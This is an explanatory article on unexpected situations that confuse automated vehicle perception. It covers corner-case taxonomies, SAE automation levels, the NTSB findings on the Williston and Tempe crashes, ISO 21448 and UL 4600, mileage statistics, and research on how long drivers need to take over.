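# Unexpected situations that confuse automated vehicle perception, and how they are detected and handled

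## What an unexpected situation is and who takes over

In July 2021, Tesla driver Jordan Nelson filmed his car's touchscreen showing one yellow traffic light after another while a bright moon hung over the road (Gulf Today, 2021). Nothing in the coverage suggests that a part was broken. The software apparently classified the round, yellow moon as the most similar object it had been trained to recognise, a yellow traffic light.

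Automated vehicles are road vehicles whose hardware and software do part or all of the driving for sustained periods. They meet more situations on the road than any designer can list, and some of these cause a fully working system to misperceive its surroundings. Engineers call such situations edge cases or corner cases. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention before a vehicle can handle it safely, where "rare" still means frequent enough to cause problems for a full-scale fleet. A situation that one driver meets once in twenty years would occur more than once a day in a fleet of ten thousand cars that each drive as much as that driver.

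Strictly speaking, an edge case pushes a single condition to an extreme, such as very poor visibility, while a corner case combines conditions that are ordinary on their own, such as moderate rain, a bend and dense traffic. Much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bolte and colleagues required a corner case to involve an unpredictable, relevant object in a relevant location, so a strange object far out in a field does not qualify.

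### From sensor data to a path

A driving system usually works in stages, starting with its sensors. Cameras record colour and shape, and only they can tell a red light from a green one. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points with exact distances. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its outlines are coarser, but it measures speed directly and works better in fog and rain. Some vehicles carry all three, while others rely mainly on cameras.

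Perception software, today mostly neural networks, turns this data into a list of objects, each with a category, a position and a speed, and estimates where the road surface is free. Prediction software then estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering, acceleration and braking. Rahmani and colleagues separate edge cases of perception from edge cases of trajectory, which arise in prediction, planning or control. This separation helps in finding causes, because an error in an early stage affects the later ones. If perception reports a yellow traffic light that isn't there and the planner slows the car, the planner has worked correctly. Some newer systems merge the stages into one network, which makes it harder to locate the source of an error.

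The perception network learns from images in which people have labelled the objects, and the labels come from a fixed list. In a common design the network computes a score z for every category on that list and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a patch of an image scores 4 for "traffic light", 1 for "street lamp" and 0 for "background". The formula gives "traffic light" a probability of about 94 percent. If the scores are instead −6, −9 and −10, every category fits far worse, but the result is the same, because only the differences between the scores count and the probabilities must add up to one. The figure means only that the patch resembles a traffic light more than anything else on the list, which may not include the right answer.

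Other detectors score each category separately, so all the scores can be low for an unfamiliar object. The detector then usually treats the object as background, even if it is lying in the lane. An unfamiliar object can therefore cause a false positive, a report of something that is not there, or a false negative, a failure to report something that is. False positives can lead to phantom braking, which is braking for a hazard that does not exist, and false negatives can lead to collisions. Either error can be a silent failure, meaning that the system does not notice it and gives no warning because its own outputs look normal.

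### Four kinds of unexpected input

An unknown object, such as a bear in the middle of a residential street, belongs to no category that the detector has learned. A familiar object in a misleading place does belong to a learned category, but its surroundings make the label unreliable, as with people pictured on a billboard. An unusual state of light, weather or road surface changes how the whole scene looks, as when days of heavy snowfall leave piles of snow along every street. An unusual event or human instruction may involve only things that the detector recognises, but the difficulty is in working out what they mean, as when a police officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign.

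The examples of the bear and the snow come from *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021), which extends a taxonomy the group first published in 2020. The taxonomy has five levels, ordered from the easiest cases to detect, in theory, to the hardest. The pixel level covers disturbances of the image, such as overexposure, and the domain level covers shifts in weather, place or time of day. The object level covers unfamiliar objects. The scene level covers known objects in unusual places or numbers, such as a fallen tree on the road or a demonstration. The scenario level covers situations that can only be recognized over a sequence of images, such as another driver running a stop sign.

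*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker and colleagues, 2021) extends the scheme to lidar and radar. It groups the levels into sensor, content and temporal layers, and adds a method layer for weaknesses of the model itself. The billboard example comes from its table, which *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces. The table also lists black cars that disappear from lidar data and dust clouds that lidar registers as objects. A scene can thus be ordinary for one sensor and difficult for another, which is a reason to carry several kinds.

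Both taxonomies cover human instructions in the least detail. Breitenstein and colleagues' examples include jaywalkers, cyclists and a construction site with too many signs, but nobody directing traffic. The police officer with the loudspeaker appears instead in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), widely known as J3016, in which the engineering association SAE International defines the levels of driving automation.

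A more basic objection is that lists of examples reflect what people find strange, whereas a trained model depends on its data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that one published scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operated exclusively in traffic jams. They propose a definition without examples. Let x be what the sensor delivers and y its correct label. The pair is a corner case if and only if it has almost no probability under the distribution of the training data:

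P(x, y) ≈ 0

If the label is new, as with a bear, the situation is called a semantic corner case. If the labels are familiar but the whole image looks new, as with snow for a model trained on summer streets, it is called a covariate corner case. The general term in machine learning for input unlike the training data is out-of-distribution input.

A corner case stops being one as soon as developers add it to the training data. The same sight can also be a different kind of corner case for different systems. The moon is an unknown object to a detector that has no category for it, while a person would call it a familiar object in a misleading place.

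The definition works less well for places and events. A known object in an odd location is a corner case only if the model has learned where such objects usually appear. Schmidt and colleagues also concede that some risks are not visible in any single image. For example, drivers slow down beside parked cars because a child they can't see might run out. Comparing input with training data can therefore catch many unknown objects and unfamiliar conditions, but it can miss an event made up of familiar parts.

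Known faults differ from unexpected situations because designers foresaw them and know what to look for. A dead pixel, a dirty lens or a worn lane marking has a recognisable signature, and a degradation detection function can check whether the sensors still detect their surroundings well enough. SAE International describes a motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system relies on a digital map or follows the car in front. If they stay hidden for longer, it prompts the driver to take over. Such checks would not have caught the moon, since the camera that recorded it was presumably clean and working. The moon is an example of what safety engineers call a triggering condition, an outside circumstance that makes a working system behave dangerously.

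The line between sensor faults and unexpected situations is not always sharp. Low sun can make the image useless without damaging the camera, and Breitenstein and colleagues classify it at the pixel level, along with dead pixels and dirt on the windscreen. Overexposure is easy to measure, so in that respect low sun is more like a fault than an unexpected object such as a bear.

### Who has to notice

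Who deals with an error depends on the level of automation. Every level below the highest applies only within an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions engineers designed the system for, including the type of road, speed, weather and time of day. One example in J3016 is a system for slow traffic in fair weather on well-kept motorways without crossings or direct access. Three of the six levels matter for unexpected situations.

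| Level | Who drives | Who must notice an error | Who brings the vehicle to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, while the system steers and controls speed | The driver, at all times | The driver |
| 3 | The system, within its operational design domain | The system; the person in the driver's seat must react to its requests and to evident breakdowns | The person, on request; the system only in some circumstances |
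| 4 | The system, within its operational design domain | The system | The system |

The levels of driving automation describe the roles that designers expect people and systems to play, which may differ from what they do in practice. A driver who stops watching the road in a Level 2 car still has a duty to watch it.

The safe end state is called the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping in the current lane, stopping on the hard shoulder and returning to the depot can all qualify. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) considers the term ambiguous, and its explanation covers what the vehicle does while stopped as well as where it stops. If nobody takes over, the manoeuvre the vehicle performs to reach this condition on its own is called a minimal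 risk manoeuvre.

At Level 3, the person may look away from the road but must remain receptive, which J3016 illustrates with a fire alarm that people can hear without having watched it. The person must react to an evident breakdown, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left, even without a warning. For everything else, the system issues a transition demand, a formal request to take over that J3016 calls a request to intervene, and then keeps driving for at least several seconds. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves where there is room, but they cannot guarantee it. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) gives the example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder. At Level 4, the vehicle must always be able to reach safety without a person.

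These duties suit broken parts better than perception errors. J3016 calls for a fallback, meaning a switch to a human driver or to a safe stop, after either a system failure or an exit from the operational design domain. It defines a system failure as a malfunction, and for Levels 1 and 2 it expressly excludes temporary lapses caused by design limits. A car that mistakes the moon for a traffic light on a clear night has not malfunctioned in this sense or left its domain. Detecting an exit from the domain also depends on perception, because at Levels 3 and 4 the system itself determines whether a change in conditions calls for a fallback. If it mistakes deep water for a wet road, it has no basis for detecting the change.

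At Level 2 the driver is supposed to watch for silent failures, which the system does not detect, but at Level 3 nobody outside the system has that task. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which replaced the 2021 edition in September 2026, summarises Level 3 as automated driving with "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". A silent failure produces no alert and may not look like a malfunction until the car behaves oddly. The person then has to work out what is happening while already taking the wheel.

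### Notice, respond, hand over

In an unexpected situation, someone or something must notice that the system's picture of the road may be wrong, the vehicle must respond safely, and if a person is needed, the handover must come in time. Handover here means transferring the driving task, or a decision about it, to a person.

An example from J3016 contains all three. A driverless Level 4 vehicle detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and it stops. A person at a distance looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. This is remote assistance, because the person answers a question while the vehicle still does all the driving. The system never identified the object. To stop, it only needed to register an obstacle that seemed unsafe to cross.

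The handling of the bag could have failed at different points, each with its own remedies. If the detector had dismissed the bag as background, the vehicle would have driven on, which would have been harmless here but disastrous with a concrete block. That perception failure could be addressed with more training data, another type of sensor, or a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks during the drive whether the main system is still reliable. If the vehicle had recognised the obstacle but stopped just beyond a blind bend, perception would have worked and the choice of response would have been at fault. Better rules for where to stop might fix that, as might a narrower operational design domain that excludes such roads. If the vehicle had stopped in a sensible place but then waited twenty minutes for an answer, neither a better detector nor a better planner would have shortened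 the queue behind it. The operator would need more staff, or a vehicle that needs help less often.

The order of the steps also depends on the level of automation. In a Level 2 car, the driver may notice the error first and take the wheel without any request, so noticing and handover happen almost at once. In a Level 3 car, the request has to come first, and the system can issue one only if it detects a problem. Lengthening the warning period from five seconds to ten therefore doesn't help a driver who gets no warning because the car has mistaken one thing for another without detecting the error.

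## 2016 to 2022: fatal crashes without a fault, and a safety standard for them

For most of the 2010s, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics was ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers list hazards for the whole vehicle, such as brakes that apply themselves at speed. They then rate each hazard and add protection to match, such as duplicate circuits, self-tests or a switch to a simpler mode. The method covers random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint, and systematic failures, such as a programming error.

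ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and it covers only faults that make the vehicle deviate from that function, as ISO explained in the introduction to a later standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The assumption is reasonable for an airbag but less so for a function that has to interpret the road, because the car can drive into something even when every component works correctly. Two fatal crashes showed this in unusual detail because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, published what the vehicles had recorded.

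### Williston, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was steering and controlling the speed. An oncoming truck turned left across the car's lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer without braking and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver.

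Tesla said publicly that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tesla confirms first 'Autopilot' death after Model S slams into tractor trailer*. In July 2016, Tesla staff gave US Senate aides two possible explanations, Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with the meeting. Either the camera and radar had both failed to detect the trailer, or the radar had detected it and the software had discounted the signal because Tesla had designed it to "tune out" structures such as bridges. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had raised the second possibility in a tweet that was later deleted, according to Global News' *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in fatal self-driving crash*.

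The investigators gave the lighting less importance than Tesla did. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the sun was high behind the car, and a witness reported no problem with glare. Tesla's account could still be right, since sunlight from behind the car could make a white trailer about as bright as the sky beyond it. Nobody could check the contrast, because the only images on the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event. The NTSB found no mechanical fault, and the collision warning and emergency braking were switched on. It concluded that the system had failed to detect the crossing truck, and that Tesla had not designed it to detect one.

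The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explained the design further in *PE 16-007* (2017), which closed its own investigation. The car braked automatically only if camera and radar agreed. The camera's processor recognised vehicles using a large collection of images of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not what NHTSA called a "true" target. The radar was tuned to vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the trailer was moving across, so its unusual orientation defeated both sensors. On a test track, the Tesla and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing or turning in its path. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic. The trailer's colour may therefore have mattered less than the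 fact that it was side-on to the car.

NHTSA found no defect, because the system had performed as designed. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's overreliance on automation, which Autopilot's design had permitted. Tesla's manual restricted the operational design domain of automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not enforce this limit, and traffic could cross the highway at Williston.

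The same kind of crash happened again almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida. Another Tesla with partial automation drove under the side of a semitrailer and lost its roof (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 2020).

### Tempe, March 2018

Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, a modified Volvo XC90, had far more equipment, including a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It drove itself around a mapped 11.2-mile loop while an employee in the driver's seat supervised. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental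 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | Detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Started again without a tracking history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Kept its course |
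| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and along the left lane | Dropped the history at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Started again without a history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Kept its course |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Found steering no longer possible; began a one-second delay |
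| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Switched off as the operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system used each object's label to predict how it would move. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", meaning unknown, and so treated it as stationary. The object's earlier positions could improve the prediction, but the system discarded them whenever the label changed. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily from left to right as a series of separate objects that were either stationary or moving along a lane.

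Labeling the person a pedestrian would have solved only part of the problem, because Uber's engineers had not programmed the system to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing only if it kept the same label long enough to measure the person's movement.

When the system finally recognised that a collision was imminent, it did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation requiring deceleration of more than 7 m/s², about 70 percent of gravity, or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the system suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator during that second. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay out of concern that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After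 the delay the system would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually.

By that point the limits left almost no chance of stopping. Deceleration that increases at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Within the same limits, a car travelling at 45 mph can stop in about 42 metres. The vehicle was still roughly 50 metres away when the lidar first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The software failed to predict her path even though the sensors had detected her in time. On this rough calculation, a correct prediction at that moment and immediate braking could have prevented the crash.

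The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system because Uber's radars and Volvo's might have interfered with each other. Simulations by Volvo and a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

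After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay and re-enabled Volvo's braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms. That result is weaker than it sounds because Uber had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which makes stopping much easier.

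### False alarms and missed hazards

In both cases, designers had accepted a greater risk of missing a hazard in return for fewer false alarms. The choice is not simply carelessness. Let p be the probability that a reported hazard is real, Cₘ the harm from failing to brake for a real hazard, and C_f the harm from braking for nothing, such as a rear-end collision. Braking causes less expected harm if

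p > C_f / (C_f + Cₘ)

If a missed hazard is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever p exceeds 1 percent. That threshold is low, but p is often very low too, because harmless objects are so common. Suppose a car passes one bridge or overhead sign per mile and its radar mistakes one in a thousand for an obstacle. The car then has a false alarm every 1,000 miles. If real emergencies occur once in 100,000 miles, there are 100 false alarms for each real one, and p is slightly below that threshold. Few drivers would keep using a system that brakes hard for no reason that often.

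Tesla described this problem in September 2016, when it announced that Autopilot would rely more on radar. Tesla explained in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) that an overhead sign on a rise in the road can look like an object on a collision course, and that by the time the slope changes, it is too late to brake. Fortune (2016) reported that even the bottom of a drinks can may look large and dangerous to radar.

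Tesla's solution was to have its cars record the positions of stationary radar objects and compare when they would have braked with what their drivers did. If several cars passed an object safely, the company could add it to a list of harmless objects. Tesla planned to let the cars act on radar only once its data showed that false braking would be rare. The list works for objects that stay in place, such as bridges, but not for a trailer that crosses a road for a few seconds. It could still help indirectly, because a system with fewer false alarms from bridges can be set to react more readily to everything else.

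Requiring two sensors to agree is another way to reduce false alarms. Suppose the camera and the radar each raise a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 harmless encounters and each miss 5 percent of real hazards. If their errors are independent, braking only when both agree reduces false alarms to one in a million harmless encounters, but the car misses nearly 10 percent of hazards. If either sensor alone can trigger the brakes, the car misses only 0.25 percent of hazards, but false alarms double to about 2 in 1,000. At Williston the errors were not independent, because the trailer's orientation affected both sensors.

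A third method is to wait for more evidence, as Uber's software did. At 45 mph, each second of waiting costs 20 metres.

The right balance between missed hazards and unnecessary braking depends on who can correct each error. An attentive driver can brake for a hazard that the car misses, but can do little about sudden braking once it has begun. This gives designers of Level 2 systems a reason to prefer misses, and Uber relied on its operator in the same way. The reasoning fails if the driver is not watching, and it does not apply to a Level 4 vehicle without a driver.

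### ISO 21448 and the four areas

ISO developed ISO 21448 to address hazards that arise without a fault. It published a 54-page forerunner, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in January 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. The 2022 version extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a chapter on monitoring vehicles after their release. In October 2025 ISO listed the standard for revision.

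The standard separates the triggering condition from the weakness it exposes in the system, which it calls a functional insufficiency. There are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification means that engineers did not specify the right behaviour for a situation, and a performance insufficiency means that a component is not capable enough. At Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The system did not include crossing as a possible goal for people there, which was an insufficiency of specification. It also kept changing its label for the person, which was a performance insufficiency.

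ISO (2022) describes how such a combination leads to harm. The triggering condition activates a weakness in one component, whose incorrect output makes the vehicle behave dangerously. Harm follows only if someone or something is in the way and nobody regains control in time. Engineers can therefore improve the component, add a second one that does not share its weakness, or make the situation easier to control.

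The standard also widens the definition of a fallback. It adds the detection of a functional insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behaviour to the grounds listed in SAE International's 2021 taxonomy. A car that detects that its perception is unreliable therefore has a reason to request help or stop even though nothing is broken, but the definition does not cover failures the car does not detect.

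ISO divides all the situations a vehicle might meet into four areas.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Developers aim to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Analysis and testing uncover situations in Area 3 and move them to Area 2, where engineers can measure them. Changing the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive then moves them to Area 1. Nobody can measure Area 3 directly, so developers need indirect evidence that it has become small.

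Both crashes involved known hazards. A research project for NHTSA reported in 2011 that automatic braking could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles, and that attempts to make it do so might increase false activations. In the Tempe investigation, operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. Both situations therefore belonged in Area 2 before the crashes, but developers had relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle them.

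### A polished tanker in the procedure

To see how the procedure deals with something rarer, suppose a carmaker is developing a Level 3 system for motorways. A tanker is standing at the back of a traffic jam, and its polished steel rear reflects the road and the sky. In the camera image, the road seems to continue. Most of the lidar's pulses bounce off at an angle and never return. The radar receives an echo, but its software tends to discount stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for bridges.

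The engineers first describe what the system should do, which includes stopping behind queues, and what its sensors can't do. They then identify the hazard, a failure to brake for a stationary vehicle, and judge how severe and how controllable it is. A crash at motorway speed could be fatal, and a driver who may look away has little chance of preventing it. Next, they set an acceptance criterion, a limit on the remaining risk, which ISO says can come from traffic statistics. In this example, the limit is one such crash per billion miles.

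The hardest step is finding the triggering conditions. Engineers go through each sensor and ask which surfaces, lighting and positions could defeat it. The tanker moves from Area 3 to Area 2 only if someone thinks of mirrors. Otherwise, the calculated limit does nothing to protect the car's occupants.

Once the engineers know about the tanker, they can choose among the kinds of measure ISO lists. They might modify the system to treat a radar echo combined with a gap in the lidar data as an obstacle. They might restrict the function, for example by reducing the maximum speed when a digital traffic service reports a jam ahead. Handing over to the driver is also on the list, but it would help here only if the car first detected a problem.

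The team then tests the sensors, the planning software and the complete vehicle with polished tankers at different distances and sun angles. It also looks for unknown hazards through long road tests and varied simulations, which might reveal a problem with a trailer carrying sheets of glass, for example. After release, the team uses reports of late braking from customers' cars to update the analysis.

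The procedure also counts false alarms as a risk. If the car treated every patch of missing lidar data as an obstacle, it might brake for puddles. An annex to the 2021 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* covers how to define and validate an acceptable rate of false activations for emergency braking.

### What UL 4600 adds

The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in 2020. The standard concentrates on the argument for safety because a developer can follow every step of a procedure and still reach a weak conclusion. The developer of a vehicle that drives without human supervision must produce a safety case, a structured set of claims with reasoning and evidence supporting each one. The standard sets no mileage target and no pass mark for perception. It includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes,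 and developers explain how they have dealt with each item or why it doesn't apply. An assessor independent of the development team then checks the case.

For the tanker, the top claim might be that the vehicle stops for any large stationary object in its lane. Supporting claims would cover each sensor, how the software combines their data, and the braking distance. A track test with ordinary trucks would support only some of these claims, and an assessor should notice that nothing in the file covers reflective surfaces.

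UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds once vehicles are on the road. An indicator for the Tempe vehicle might have counted how often the label of a tracked object changed within five seconds. A high count would have shown, long before a collision, that the system could not predict movement reliably. However, developers write the argument themselves, so even a well-written safety case can omit a hazard that the engineers overlooked. The lists of prompts and the independent assessor reduce this risk but do not remove it.

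### Whether enough miles reveal the rest

A simpler proposal is to find unknown hazards by driving until they appear. After the Williston crash, Tesla said the death was the first known in 130 million miles of Autopilot driving and called this a better record than the average for human drivers, according to DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016). Statistical analysis can show how strongly that figure supports the comparison.

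Suppose serious events happen independently at a constant rate r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if no event occurs in n miles, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this rule in *Driving to Safety* (2016), when the American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Automated vehicles would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate to within 20 percent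 would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

For one event, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so Tesla's 130 million miles were compatible with as many as 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times the average. The comparison was also unequal because a human supervised the Autopilot miles and Tesla intended the system mainly for highways, which tend to be safer per mile than other roads.

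A fleet of 3,000 cars on the same schedule would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in five months. But this calculation assumes that the software and the roads stay the same. Miles driven before a major software update are weaker evidence about the updated system, and a fleet that moves from Arizona to a snowy city meets different conditions.

Test driving also helps only if developers act on what they learn from it. Uber's fleet had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, according to the NTSB, or about 560,000 miles. The operators had encountered jaywalkers, but the software still had no goal for them.

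Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the benefit of finding and fixing surprises depends on how their frequency is distributed. If a few kinds of surprise account for most of the risk, testing finds them quickly. But if the distribution has a heavy tail, most of the risk comes from a huge number of kinds that are each extremely rare, and fixing the ones that have appeared barely reduces the total risk.

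Two invented fleets make the difference clear. Both meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first fleet faces 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles, each fleet has met about 100 surprises. The first has seen every kind about ten times, and if engineers fix them all, almost no risk remains. The second has seen about 100 different kinds once each. Fixing them all leaves 99,900 kinds and reduces the risk by 0.1 percent. In general, if kind i occurs at rate rᵢ and engineers fix every kind that has appeared, the expected remaining rate after n miles is

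Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢn)

The two fleets differ in how many of their surprises are repeats, not in the total number. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises. The result is close to zero for the first fleet and close to 100 percent for the second. Developers who keep finding new problems and rarely see old ones again have evidence of a heavy tail, even if their crash rate looks good.

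The seriousness of the heavy tail depends on what counts as a separate kind of surprise. A sofa, a ladder and a dead deer are different rare objects, but a car that stops for anything solid in its lane can handle all three the same way. The argument is strongest for surprises that each need their own solution, but nobody knows how many of those there are because there is no complete list of surprises.

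Supporters of simulation and targeted testing reply that developers don't have to wait for rare events. In the tanker example, the limit was one crash per billion miles. If a car meets a stationary polished tanker once in 10 million miles, it must fail in no more than one of every 100 encounters to stay within that limit. By the rule of three, 300 successful tests in a row would show this with 95 percent confidence, if the tests represent real encounters. Ordinary driving would take about 3 billion miles to produce 300 encounters.

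Simulation extends this idea to many situations at once. In a technique called importance sampling, the program makes dangerous behaviour more common than it is in traffic, then corrects for this when counting crashes. If a situation x has probability p(x) on real roads and q(x) in the simulation, each simulated crash counts with the weight p(x)/q(x). For example, if a dangerous lane change occurs in one of 10,000 real encounters but one of ten simulated ones, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated road users to create such situations and reported that evaluation became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

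NHTSA's track tests after Williston support the case for targeted testing, because one series of tests with an artificial vehicle exposed a weakness more clearly than millions of miles of driving by Tesla's customers had. However, the testers knew by then to try crossing traffic. A search can find only failures that occur in the situations it covers, and the weights are only as accurate as the estimate of how common each situation is. The simulated camera, lidar and radar must also give misleading readings in the same situations as the real ones. If a simulator drew the back of every tanker in matt grey, the car in the example would pass every test. Software that generates unfamiliar test scenes can widen the search, but engineers still have to check whether real sensors would respond to those scenes as the simulated ones do.

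## 2017 to 2023: how long a person needs to take over

Tesla and Uber both relied on the person in the driver's seat to catch what their systems missed. A Level 3 system also relies on that person, but it lets them look away from the road and is supposed to warn them in time to take over. Researchers began testing whether people can take over in time years before anyone could buy such a car. Most of their experiments gave the driver a warning, so they are much better evidence of how well people respond to a warning than of how well people notice an error without one.

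The usual measure is the take-over time, which runs from the take-over request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate braking, steering or button press. The time budget runs from the same moment until the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of what the system can handle. The take-over time must be short enough to leave time for the manoeuvre within this budget.

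### Five seconds or seven

An early experiment, *"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), compared two time budgets for taking over. In a simulator, 32 BMW employees worked on a visually demanding task on a screen while the car drove itself at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved and revealed an accident blocking the lane, and at the same moment the system asked the driver to take over. Half of the participants had five seconds (167 metres) before impact, and the others had seven seconds (233 metres). A comparison group drove the same route by hand and received no warning.

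Participants given five seconds to take over started braking after 2.1 seconds on average and steering after 2.3. Those given seven seconds started after 3.1 and 3.7. The group with less time reacted faster but drove worse. Three people in it stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, few of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The middle lane was empty, but some of these lane changes could have caused collisions if a car had been in the blind spot.

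Braking and swerving were also much harsher than in manual driving. Acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s² among distracted drivers given five seconds' warning and 5.7 among those given seven, against 2.9 and 1.8 for people who had been driving all along. The difference between the two warning times was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 15 and 13 usable participants. Distracted drivers given seven seconds had more time left after their first reaction than manual drivers given five, yet they still manoeuvred more violently, so the two extra seconds did not make up for having missed the preceding minutes of traffic.

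### The average and the slowest drivers

People react as fast as they can in an emergency, so emergency experiments provide little information about ordinary handovers, such as one before a motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take control in a simulator when nothing was wrong. The drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper. According to EE World Online, they were between 20 and 52 years old, travelled at 70 mph and received a request every 30 to 45 seconds.

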